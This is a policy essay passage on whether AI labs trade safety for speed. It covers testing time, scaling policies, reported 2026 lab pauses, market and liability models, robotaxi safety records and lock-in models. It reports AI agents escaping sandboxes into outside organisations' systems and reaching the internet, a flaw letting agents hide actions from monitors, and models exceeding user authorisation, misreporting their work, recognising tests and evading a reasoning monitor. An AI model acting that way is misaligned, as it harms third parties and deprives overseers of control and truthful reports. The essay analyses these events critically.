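The earliest reports of companies cutting safety for speed concern testing time. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its model GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. Testers had about six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. One of them told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

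Both accounts relied heavily on people who did not give their names. Shorter tests are not always worse, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But automated questions find only the problems that somebody thought to ask about, and the GPT-4 tester's example suggests that people need time to discover the rest. When a company sets a launch date before testing is finished, any problem its testers find can also disrupt the launch.

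### Rules that depend on rivals

Leading developers publish policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards they will then apply. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

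This resembles the strategy of starting with Safe and then copying the rival. If every developer starts carefully, nobody has reason to use the clause. But one careless release could give every company with a similar clause a reason to relax, even those that would have preferred to stay careful. The public announcement offers some protection, because outsiders could dispute whether the rival's system was as dangerous as the company claimed.

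Anthropic changed its rules more openly in February 2026. It had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The news site Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the new version dropped this pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

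Anthropic's caution now depends on the size of its lead, like that of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A company in a close race can argue that pausing alone would only let a less careful company take the lead. Any of the leading companies could make the same argument, so if they all followed this rule, they would race until one of them was clearly ahead. This is the most direct evidence for the premise, because a company known for its concern with safety wrote the effect of competition into its own policy.

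However, a policy describes what a company intends to do, and later in 2026 the companies acted more cautiously than these clauses suggest.

### What OpenAI held back in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In the following months, OpenAI held back a series of training runs and products.

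| What OpenAI held back | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in | From July, with runs resuming case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The break-in, and signs that the coming model Astra could be dangerous in cyberattacks | Two weeks |
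| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| The advanced cybersecurity functions of GPT-6 Astra | Tests before release | Limited to a small group at first |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent that reached the internet during training | 11 days, until 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests before release | Scrapped, with a successor on 17 November |

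OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is the company's own account of the summer. Its engineers rebuilt the environments in which models run code so that a fault in one service would no longer open a path to the internet. They also extended their monitoring, which had focused on the work they considered riskiest and had missed some runs in which models used tools. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, many runs involving Astra were still waiting to move to the new environments, and the company was moving its safety and alignment work first.

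The slowdown was partial. Fortune reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. In TIME, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that OpenAI shifted resources toward safety. The company restarted its large run on 28 August after adding new requirements for training environments, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* (2026).

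### A weaker product for most customers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a month after first concluding that the model might reach Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

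Most customers did not get all of that capability. OpenAI offered the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group first and trained the public version to refuse more requests. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that when the company tested attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The roughly one in twelve attempts that succeeded against Astra would still have had to get past OpenAI's other checks on misuse.

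This kind of behaviour would count against the premise, since OpenAI knowingly sold most people a weaker product than it could have, but the sacrifice was small. An office worker who uses Astra for spreadsheets loses nothing when the model refuses to attack a network, so OpenAI gave up only part of the model's value to one group of customers. A public disaster caused by the unrestricted model would also have been very bad for business.

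### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to train without internet access got around the restriction and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to dismiss certain alerts. If this was one of them, the response took about five times as long as allowed.

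OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services, and used them to escape from isolated environments and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October with internet access cut off. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

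Outside reviewers also found problems. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. In October they reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

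The findings suggest that the time was well spent, because agents broke out of environments that OpenAI had already strengthened over the summer. They also show that the company knew little about its own defences while it was training the models those defences were supposed to contain.

### The model that did not ship

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but announced in late September that it would not. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and sometimes inaccurately described what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

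Jain gave persistence as an example, Mint reports. Users dislike a model that gives up when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was built to complete long tasks with little help. But a model that keeps trying is also more likely to continue when it should stop and ask for permission. The refusal experiments on open models did not measure this kind of tradeoff between safety and performance. OpenAI would have had to make the model less persistent to make it safer, and it decided that the version it had was not safe enough.

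Shelving a finished flagship model is stronger evidence of restraint than adding a filter to one. A company that cared only about speed could have released it with a warning and fixed the faults later, as software companies often do. Still, customers want an agent that stays within its instructions and reports its work truthfully, so the company had both commercial and safety reasons to shelve the model.

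### Did OpenAI lose ground?

OpenAI's delays are evidence against the premise only if they set the company back. Its pauses in reinforcement learning totaled 25 days, and it kept releasing products throughout. According to its own list of releases, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, in the middle of the second pause. It released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, the day after the news that the larger GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's standard price per token. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October.

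OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better Astra than they would have for the planned October launch. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multi-step professional work, at a fraction of the cost. This is the company's own claim about one benchmark, but it suggests that OpenAI remained competitive despite the delay. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had postponed its stock market listing until the following year, though companies do that for many reasons.

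OpenAI therefore lost research time and some revenue through its restraint, but apparently kept its position. It is still unclear what the company would do if safety required a year's delay, or if a rival were about to take most of its customers. Kokotajlo's example of a project that loses everything by finishing 100 days late is also untested, since neither pause lasted more than two weeks.

The replacement also had some of the faults that had kept its predecessor off the market. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted at length by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports to the user. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that read its reasoning.

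OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was much worse than GPT-6.2, or it may have accepted a fault in November that it had rejected in September. Comparing GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show which explanation is right. thezvi argues that similar scores are bad news in any case, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them, and more capable models need to be safer.

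### Anthropic and Meta

Like OpenAI, Anthropic slowed down. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Only six months before the announcement, the company had dropped its general pledge to pause, but it still paused when it saw a specific reason.

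Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. His remark is weaker evidence than OpenAI's dated pauses because he was suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and an example of a company slowing down by itself helped his case.

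These episodes overlapped, which makes each harder to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their training in the same summer, so neither fell as far behind the other as it would have by stopping alone. The companies may have been responding to each other, like volunteers who played Safe after their rival had done so. But both had also just discovered that their agents were breaking into other people's systems, which would explain the pauses by itself. By September the chief executives of both companies were calling for a slower pace across the industry.

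### Before the harm or after it?

A company that slows down only after an accident has already taken the risk, as expected under the premise. By this test, OpenAI's decisions about training look worse than its decisions about products. It paused training in August after its agents had entered the systems of at least five other organisations, though the pause was also partly a precaution because test results suggested Astra might be dangerous. It paused again in September after another escape, in which the agent only contacted a chatbot. The Straits Times reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

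OpenAI acted earlier with products. It limited Astra's cyber functions and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests, before the public had used either. Rai reports that Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

One likely reason for the difference is who suffers when something goes wrong. A released model that exceeds its instructions harms OpenAI's customers, who can complain or leave. An agent that escapes during training may harm a company with no connection to OpenAI, and until July 2026 OpenAI could treat that danger as hypothetical. Delays during training also matter most in a race, because every later product depends on that training.

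The timing also makes it hard to know whether the caution will last. The pauses came during months of bad publicity, when continuing as before would also have hurt the companies. If the incidents stop and the public loses interest, the companies will face the same rivals with less reason to hold back. OpenAI did make some changes that would outlast the attention, including stronger isolation for code that models write and wider monitoring. But monitoring takes a lot of computing, and a company could reduce it later without anyone outside noticing.

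## Do buyers choose the safer system?

The argument's third premise is that customers won't leave a company when it drops its precautions. If they did, companies would have a lasting reason to keep their precautions. In theory, buyers reward safety when they would suffer the harm themselves, can judge the danger before they buy, and can switch to another seller. Driverless taxis meet these conditions better than most AI products do, and the company that expanded cautiously now leads that market. But regulators seem to have contributed more to its lead than passengers did.

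### When a buyer pays for safety

Suppose a company can rent one of two AI agents (the figures are invented). The cheaper agent costs £100 a month and does £60 of accidental damage a month on average. The safer one costs £130 and does £10 of damage. A company that bears all the damage pays £160 with the cheaper agent and £140 with the safer one, so it chooses the safer one. If the company bears only 40% of the damage and other people bear the rest, its totals are £124 and £134, so it chooses the cheaper one. The safer agent costs £30 more and prevents £50 of damage, so it saves the company money only if the company bears more than 60% of the damage.

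Customers have more reason to pay for an agent that won't delete their own files than for one that won't break into a stranger's server.

Even a buyer who bears all the harm may not be able to tell which agent is safer. The economist George Akerlof illustrated this problem with second-hand cars in his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*. Suppose half the cars are good and half are bad, and only the sellers know which is which. A good car is worth £10,000 to a buyer, and its owner won't sell for less than £8,000. A bad car is worth £4,000 to a buyer, and its owner will accept £3,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, £7,000. The owners of good cars then refuse to sell, buyers realise that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to £4,000 or less. Similarly, if customers can't tell the two agents apart, the developer of the safer one can't charge the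 extra £30, and has to either lose money or drop its precautions.

A guarantee can solve this problem. If each developer promised to pay for accidents, the promise would cost the careful developer £10 a month and the careless one £60. Their prices would rise to £140 and £160, and the customer could get the safer agent by choosing the cheaper one. But a guarantee covers only damage that somebody can trace to the agent and that the developer can afford. Unlike Akerlof's sellers, AI developers are also unsure how safe their own products are, as OpenAI's September pause showed.

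Buyers' behavior when safety slows them down is better evidence of their preferences than their survey answers. Programmers switched off permission checks in many Claude Code sessions, even though they bear much of the harm when a coding agent damages their files. They may have done so more from dislike of constant interruptions than from indifference to danger, since some business customers adopted the faster auto mode. Buyers are therefore much more likely to adopt a precaution that takes little of their time than one that makes them wait.

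### Who pays for a safer model?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which accidents cost the buyer money. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The language model lowers each agency's costs but sometimes causes accidents, for example by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a fine.

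Both sides can prevent accidents by collecting more data for safety training. The provider first decides how much to collect and then bargains with each firm separately over a fee. Each firm then decides how much data of its own to add. The firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / N^β

where N is the effective amount of safety data from both sources, and a is the cost with a perfectly trained model. The number b sets how expensive the remaining accidents are, and β sets how quickly more data prevents them. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the data halves the avoidable cost of accidents.

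A firm adds safety data until the next example would cost as much as it saves, so it adds less when the provider supplies more. Suppose a travel agency wants the equivalent of 1,000 examples for its chatbot. If the provider supplies 600, the agency adds 400, and if the provider supplies 900, the agency adds 100. The chatbot is equally safe in both cases, and becomes safer only if the provider supplies more than 1,000. A law that makes the provider do more safety training may therefore only shift work from the agency to the provider, whereas a sufficiently strict minimum standard for the finished chatbot raises the total amount of safety training.

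In the main version of the model, the provider suffers no direct loss from accidents. It invests in safety because firms will pay more for a safer product, but it receives only part of the benefit. If extra training cost the provider £60,000 and saved each of ten agencies £10,000, it would be worth £100,000 to the agencies together. But if the provider could obtain only half of each agency's saving through higher fees, it would earn £50,000 and refuse to do the training. With twenty agencies, it would earn £100,000 and go ahead. The ten agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider more, but each bargains alone, after the provider has decided whether to do the training. The shortfall is worse with fees per token than with flat subscriptions, because fees per token raise the cost of every sale and leave the provider with a smaller share of the benefit.

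### When competition makes firms safer

Competition made developers less careful in the race models, but in Tsoy's model it usually makes the firms that use AI spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. With five firms selling fairly similar products (0.8 on the model's scale, where 1 means identical), a small fall in one firm's costs is worth about 3.7 times as much to that firm as to the industry, because its rivals lose most of what it gains.

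Adding firms also lowers each firm's profit, so each has less reason to invest. But it gives the provider more customers to pay for the same training. As the number of firms grows, total safety investment can therefore fall at first and rise later.

The two kinds of model lead to different conclusions mainly because they rest on different assumptions about accidents. In the race models, a developer who cuts safety gets ahead and may never face the consequences. In the market model, accidents cost the firm that has them money every month. The market model also assumes that safety training never makes the product less useful, and that everyone knows how safe the product is. It covers toxic language and bad advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, which a firm can't learn about by counting monthly accidents. It shows that a market can reward ordinary reliability, which is a much weaker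 result than showing that a market will reward preventing disasters.

### Adopt AI or leave the market

The main results also assume that AI is helpful but not essential, so a firm that refuses to pay the provider's fee can carry on without it. In an appendix, Tsoy considers firms that must adopt AI or close. These firms respond to the provider's safety work as the others do, because they lose the same amount in an accident whether or not they had an alternative. The provider's own investment changes, but Tsoy doesn't calculate in which direction.

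The model's logic suggests that a provider's incentive to improve safety would fall or stay the same if firms could not survive without AI, at least with subscription fees. When a firm can survive without AI, a safer model helps its rivals and makes going without AI worse, so the provider can charge the firm more. If the firm would close without AI, a safer model can't make going without it any worse. The provider can then charge only for the increase in the firm's actual profit, which is small because its rivals get the same improvement.

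### Liability and insurance

A law that makes businesses pay for the harm they cause gives buyers a reason to care about outsiders. In a 2024 case much like the travel agency example, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him.

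Moving such costs to the model's provider may change little. Tsoy finds that if the law splits an existing liability between provider and firm, the amount of safety work and everyone's profits stay the same, because the provider raises its fees to cover its share. This assumes each side can foresee the cost and pay it.

In the model, a firm's incentive to invest in safety depends on the avoidable cost of accidents multiplied by the product's profitability. A new liability raises the avoidable cost but lowers profitability. If it doubles the avoidable cost and reduces profitability by 10%, the incentive rises by 80%. If it adds only 20% to the avoidable cost and reduces profitability by 40%, the incentive falls by 28%. Liability therefore works best for harms that safety work can prevent, because a penalty for accidents that nobody knows how to avoid mostly makes the product less profitable.

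Insurers could help buyers who can't judge safety for themselves by charging less to businesses that use safer systems. Some avoid the risk instead. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. An exclusion gives the business more reason to choose carefully, because it bears the loss itself. But the business can no longer compare premiums to learn which system is safer, and a small uninsured company facing a very large claim can go bankrupt and leave the victim unpaid.

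### Three driverless car companies

Driverless cars are a useful test because their makers had to choose between expanding quickly and proving that the cars were safe. Passengers risk their own lives, and crashes happen in public. Three American companies had very different results.

| Company | What happened | Who intervened | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber | A test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 | Uber stopped its tests and Arizona suspended its permission | Uber agreed to sell the programme in December 2020 |
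| Cruise, owned by General Motors | A robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023 | California suspended its permits | General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024 |
| Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet | Robotaxis entered a closed construction zone in November 2026 | California barred them from freeways | Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide but kept its city service |

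Uber's crash involved an explicit trade-off between safety and performance. Federal investigators reported that Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied on a human operator to intervene. The operator was watching a video on her phone. Uber had sent its cars to Arizona in late 2016 after California objected to its testing without a permit, so California's caution did not prevent the risk. In the summer of 2017, Uber's self-driving unit asked RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, to help it find a way to measure safety, so the company was evidently unsure how to tell whether its cars were safe enough.

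In the Cruise accident, a car with a human driver first hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise lost its permits, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles also accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. The department had first heard an account of the accident that left out the dragging.

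Waymo took longer to expand. Its process begins with trials on closed courses and continues with phased tests on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The company now operates in 15 American cities, and its November recalls covered 4,488 driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The Los Angeles Times calls it "the virtually undisputed leader in the robotaxi race" (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

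### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo's own analysis covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities. That is an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,025. For crashes causing serious injury or death, Waymo reports a 95% reduction, or about three crashes instead of 58.

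The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent group, studied older data from about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It also found that the robotaxis were safer, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The robotaxis did worse than human drivers in only one of the four markets, Austin. The 68% and 82% figures count different kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other.

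Waymo crashes have become more common as the fleet has grown. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counts 69 in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025, and 186 in 2026 by early October. More than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury, and in 82 the Waymo was standing still. Crashes per mile have been falling, so a resident may see more crashes even as each trip becomes safer.

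Deaths are still too rare to compare. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* calculates how far a car must travel without a fatal crash before we can be 99% confident that it is safer than a human driver. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) puts this at 482 million kilometres. The chance that a driver with the human fatal crash rate has no fatal crash over a distance d is

e^(−d/D)

where D is the average distance between fatal crashes. This chance falls to 1% when d is about 4.6 times D, so the figure implies one fatal crash every 105 million kilometres or so. Waymo's 270 million miles are about 435 million kilometres, over which human drivers would have had about four. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo and reports that the company did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Such small numbers can't establish whether the cars prevent deaths,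 although the fall in serious injuries suggests that they do.

Averages also hide particular weaknesses. Quartz (2026) notes that the data come only from city roads that the company had mapped beforehand. The cars have had trouble with situations that human drivers usually recognise:

- In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles after robotaxis passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Federal regulators are now examining whether the repair worked, because most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed it, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports.
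- In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.
- Also in May, it stopped freeway rides because its cars were entering construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 of them. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* gives July as the date when they returned to the freeways. In November three of them drove into another closed construction zone.

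Federal agencies are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. A company's cars can therefore have a far better average record than human drivers and still fail repeatedly at one kind of task.

### Passengers, regulators and a rich parent company

The outcome favours the cautious company, but it is weak evidence that passengers chose safety. Uber's and Cruise's victims were pedestrians, not customers who could switch to a competitor. The California department that stopped Cruise's service did so regardless of what passengers wanted. When it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, so passengers had little reason to leave. The ban still hurts Waymo's business, since it may change the length and cost of rides compared with Uber or Lyft, according to Engadget.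 Regulators made Waymo lose business over a danger to road workers, which passengers probably would not have done on their own.

Crashes in public made that regulation easier. A bystander can film a robotaxi that ignores a police officer, and a regulator can check the footage against the company's account. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that video of a Waymo trying to get around highway patrol cars circulated widely before the ban became public. Companies must also report crashes to federal authorities, so outside researchers can compare the companies' records.

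Money matters too, since Alphabet's backing let Waymo test for years with little revenue. Uber sold its programme during the pandemic, when its main business had lost many passengers, so the crash may not have been decisive. But a rich parent can't be the whole explanation, because General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before giving up, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition.

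Waymo also started early, as a Google project in 2009. It expanded slowly but did not arrive late, so its success doesn't show that a safer system can overtake a less safe one already in wide use. And three companies are too few to separate the effect of caution from that of better technology, which Waymo may also have had.

Passengers will soon have more choice, because Amazon's Zoox and Tesla are putting driverless taxis on the road. Federal regulators began investigating Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. The premise will gain support if a company with a worse crash record takes most of the passengers by charging lower fares, and lose support if passengers pay more to ride with the company that has the better record.

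### When waiting costs lives

People can also die because caution delays a technology that would have saved them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes Nidhi Kalra and David Groves's simulation of American road deaths. They compared selling driverless cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect.

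| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sold | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when first sold | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-introduction scenario, autonomous cars become about 90% safer than today's human drivers by 2035. Kalra and Groves tested 500 combinations of assumptions, and early introduction saved more lives in most of them in the short term and in all of them in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* puts the possible benefit at thousands of lives over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30.

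Cars that are 10% safer save few people at first. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and if such cars drove 5% of all miles, they would prevent about 185 deaths a year. Most of the benefit comes later, because early sales start the slow replacement of old cars and because the simulation assumes that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that the user, not the model, supplies the assumptions about how quickly cars will spread and improve, along with others such as whether people will travel more. The model then calculates the resulting deaths.

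Waymo's record casts some doubt on the assumption about learning. Its fleet of a few thousand cars appears to have cut serious injuries by 95%, and the 270 million miles in its analysis are less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. If a company can make its cars that safe before wide deployment, waiting does less harm than the simulation suggests. But Waymo's result comes from mapped city roads, whereas the simulation concerns cars that people could buy and use all over the country. Waymo also learned by driving on public roads, so its record supports limited early deployment but doesn't show that a company could reach the same safety in a laboratory.

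Regulators would also struggle to tell when a car has become 10% safer. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) uses "positive risk balance" to mean that a car is safer than a human driver, and warns against relying only on a comparison with the national death rate, because the car may drive on different roads and may shift danger onto pedestrians. By a common statistical rule of thumb, distinguishing a 10% difference from chance takes about 400 fatal crashes. At one fatal crash every 105 million kilometres, that would require roughly 40 billion kilometres of driving, more than 90 times what Waymo's analysis covers. A regulator would have to rely on minor crashes and hope that they predict deaths.

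Kalra doesn't recommend deploying cars as soon as they become slightly better than average. She warns that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome, and she thinks the best time is probably somewhere in between. The crashes of 2018 and 2023 badly damaged the companies responsible, while Waymo kept expanding. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles and states that this did not influence the research.

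### From cars to language models

Some of this experience applies to language models. A regulator or developer can restrict the most dangerous use of a system and allow the rest, as California did with freeways and OpenAI did with Astra's cybersecurity functions. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also change it for every customer at once, much as Waymo updates its fleet. But a developer can't recall the copies of a model once it has published the parameters.

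However, buyers and regulators will find it harder to judge a language model's safety than a car's. Police can usually establish when and where a crash happened and which vehicles were involved, but a company may not know that an agent has been inside its network until the developer tells it. Language models have no obvious equivalent of crashes per mile, because the same model writes poems and manages servers, and one hour of work can be far more dangerous than another. A good test record is also weaker evidence for a model than for a car, because some models can recognise tests.

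The case for early deployment is also different for language models than for cars. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so we know how many deaths safer cars could prevent, and a bad crash kills a few people. Language models may also bring large benefits, and people could die if a model that helps find medicines is delayed. But if a model could cause a disaster that affects millions of people, its developer can't estimate the likelihood of that disaster from a long series of small accidents.

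The need for a permit may be the most important difference between driverless cars and language models. Waymo needs approval from California's regulators to carry passengers there, and they can restrict it within days of an incident. Most AI developers can release a model to customers in many countries without a permit. Regulators of driverless cars protected people who weren't customers, but for many uses of language models, no authority has that power. The developer's caution therefore depends more on buyers, who often can't see the danger and may not be the people it would harm.

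## Does the system that spreads first stay?

The argument's fourth premise is that whichever system spreads first will be hard to replace. If that is true, a less safe system that spread first could outlast better ones, but a safer system that spread first would also be hard to replace. The evidence for AI is mixed. The most capable model usually loses first place within weeks, but the companies that supply the models keep their users for longer. Nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has published the parameters.

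### A head start against faster growth

Suppose two AI systems launch with the same number of users. The safer one launches T months earlier, and its use grows at a constant rate r_s. Its rival performs better or costs less, so its use grows at a higher rate, r_u. This model is only an illustration, with invented figures. After t months the safer system has grown for t months and its rival for t − T, so they are level when r_s t = r_u (t − T). The rival therefore overtakes after

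t = T / (1 − r_s/r_u)

months. With a four-month head start, the safer system stays ahead for 40 months if it grows 90% as fast as its rival, but for only eight months if it grows half as fast. If safety slowed its growth by just 1%, it would stay ahead for 400 months.

The safer system finishes in first place only if the market fills before the rival overtakes it. The table assumes a four-month head start, 1,000 users for each system at its launch, and a market of 100 million.

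| Rival's users double every | Safer system's growth, compared with rival's | Rival would overtake after | Market is full after | Safer system's share when full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 90% | 40 months | 35 months | 54% |
| 1 month | 90% | 40 months | 18 months | 82% |
| 2 months | 50% | 8 months | 37 months | Under 1% |
| 1 month | 50% | 8 months | 21 months | About 1% |

The date when the rival overtakes the safer system depends on the ratio of their growth rates, not on how fast the market grows. Rapid market growth therefore helps a safer system that is only slightly slower, because the market fills before the rival can catch up. In a market that fills in 24 months, the safer system needs a head start of 2.4 months to finish first if it grows 90% as fast as its rival, and 12 months if it grows half as fast.

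The model leaves out much of what happens in real markets. Growth slows as a market fills. Customers leave, and developers cut prices and copy each other's methods. Companies also replace their AI systems long before 40 months have passed. New systems rarely start from equal size, because a company that already has hundreds of millions of users can offer them its next system immediately. The model also keeps each growth rate fixed, whereas in theories of lock-in, having more users can speed up growth.

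### How an early lead can grow

The economist W. Brian Arthur illustrated this with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once clearly more drivers use one side, the rest have good reason to join them. The winning side depends on chance and may not be the better one. After everyone has settled on a side, offering individual drivers a small reward would not get them to switch.

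Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modeled this with two technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose half of all buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B, each by 19 points, and every earlier buyer of a technology adds one point to its value. Buyers arrive in random order and at first buy what they prefer. But if A gets 20 buyers ahead, it becomes the better choice even for people who prefer B, and everyone buys A from then on. Sooner or later, one technology will reach that lead by chance. If they start level, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a head start of ten buyers raises A's chance to 75%.

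The worse technology can also win when all buyers are alike. Suppose A is worth 10 points at first and gains one with each purchase, while B is worth 8 and gains two. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, so nobody ever buys B, although B would have been worth more from the fourth buyer on if everyone had chosen it. A government could have persuaded the first buyer to choose B with a subsidy of just over two points. After 100 people have bought A, the subsidy would have to be more than 102 points. If AI markets work like this, favouring safer designs is much cheaper before one design has spread.

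Buyers' expectations can make lock-in worse, according to *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). If people think one technology will win, they have a reason to choose it now.

However, the 1983 model assumes that buyers keep what they buy, that the version they bought never changes, and that no company owns or prices either technology. Lock-in is less likely with AI because subscribers can leave at the end of the month, developers update products already in use, and a newcomer can cut its prices to attract early customers.

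It is also unclear how much AI systems benefit from having more users. In high-tech markets, a technology that gets ahead gains a larger network of users, which increases its advantage, as the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* explains. But a chatbot, unlike a telephone, is nearly as useful to its only user as to one of millions. Popularity helps an AI system mainly by bringing in revenue to develop the next model, showing its developer where it fails, and attracting programmers who build tools for it.

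### The reactor that began in a submarine

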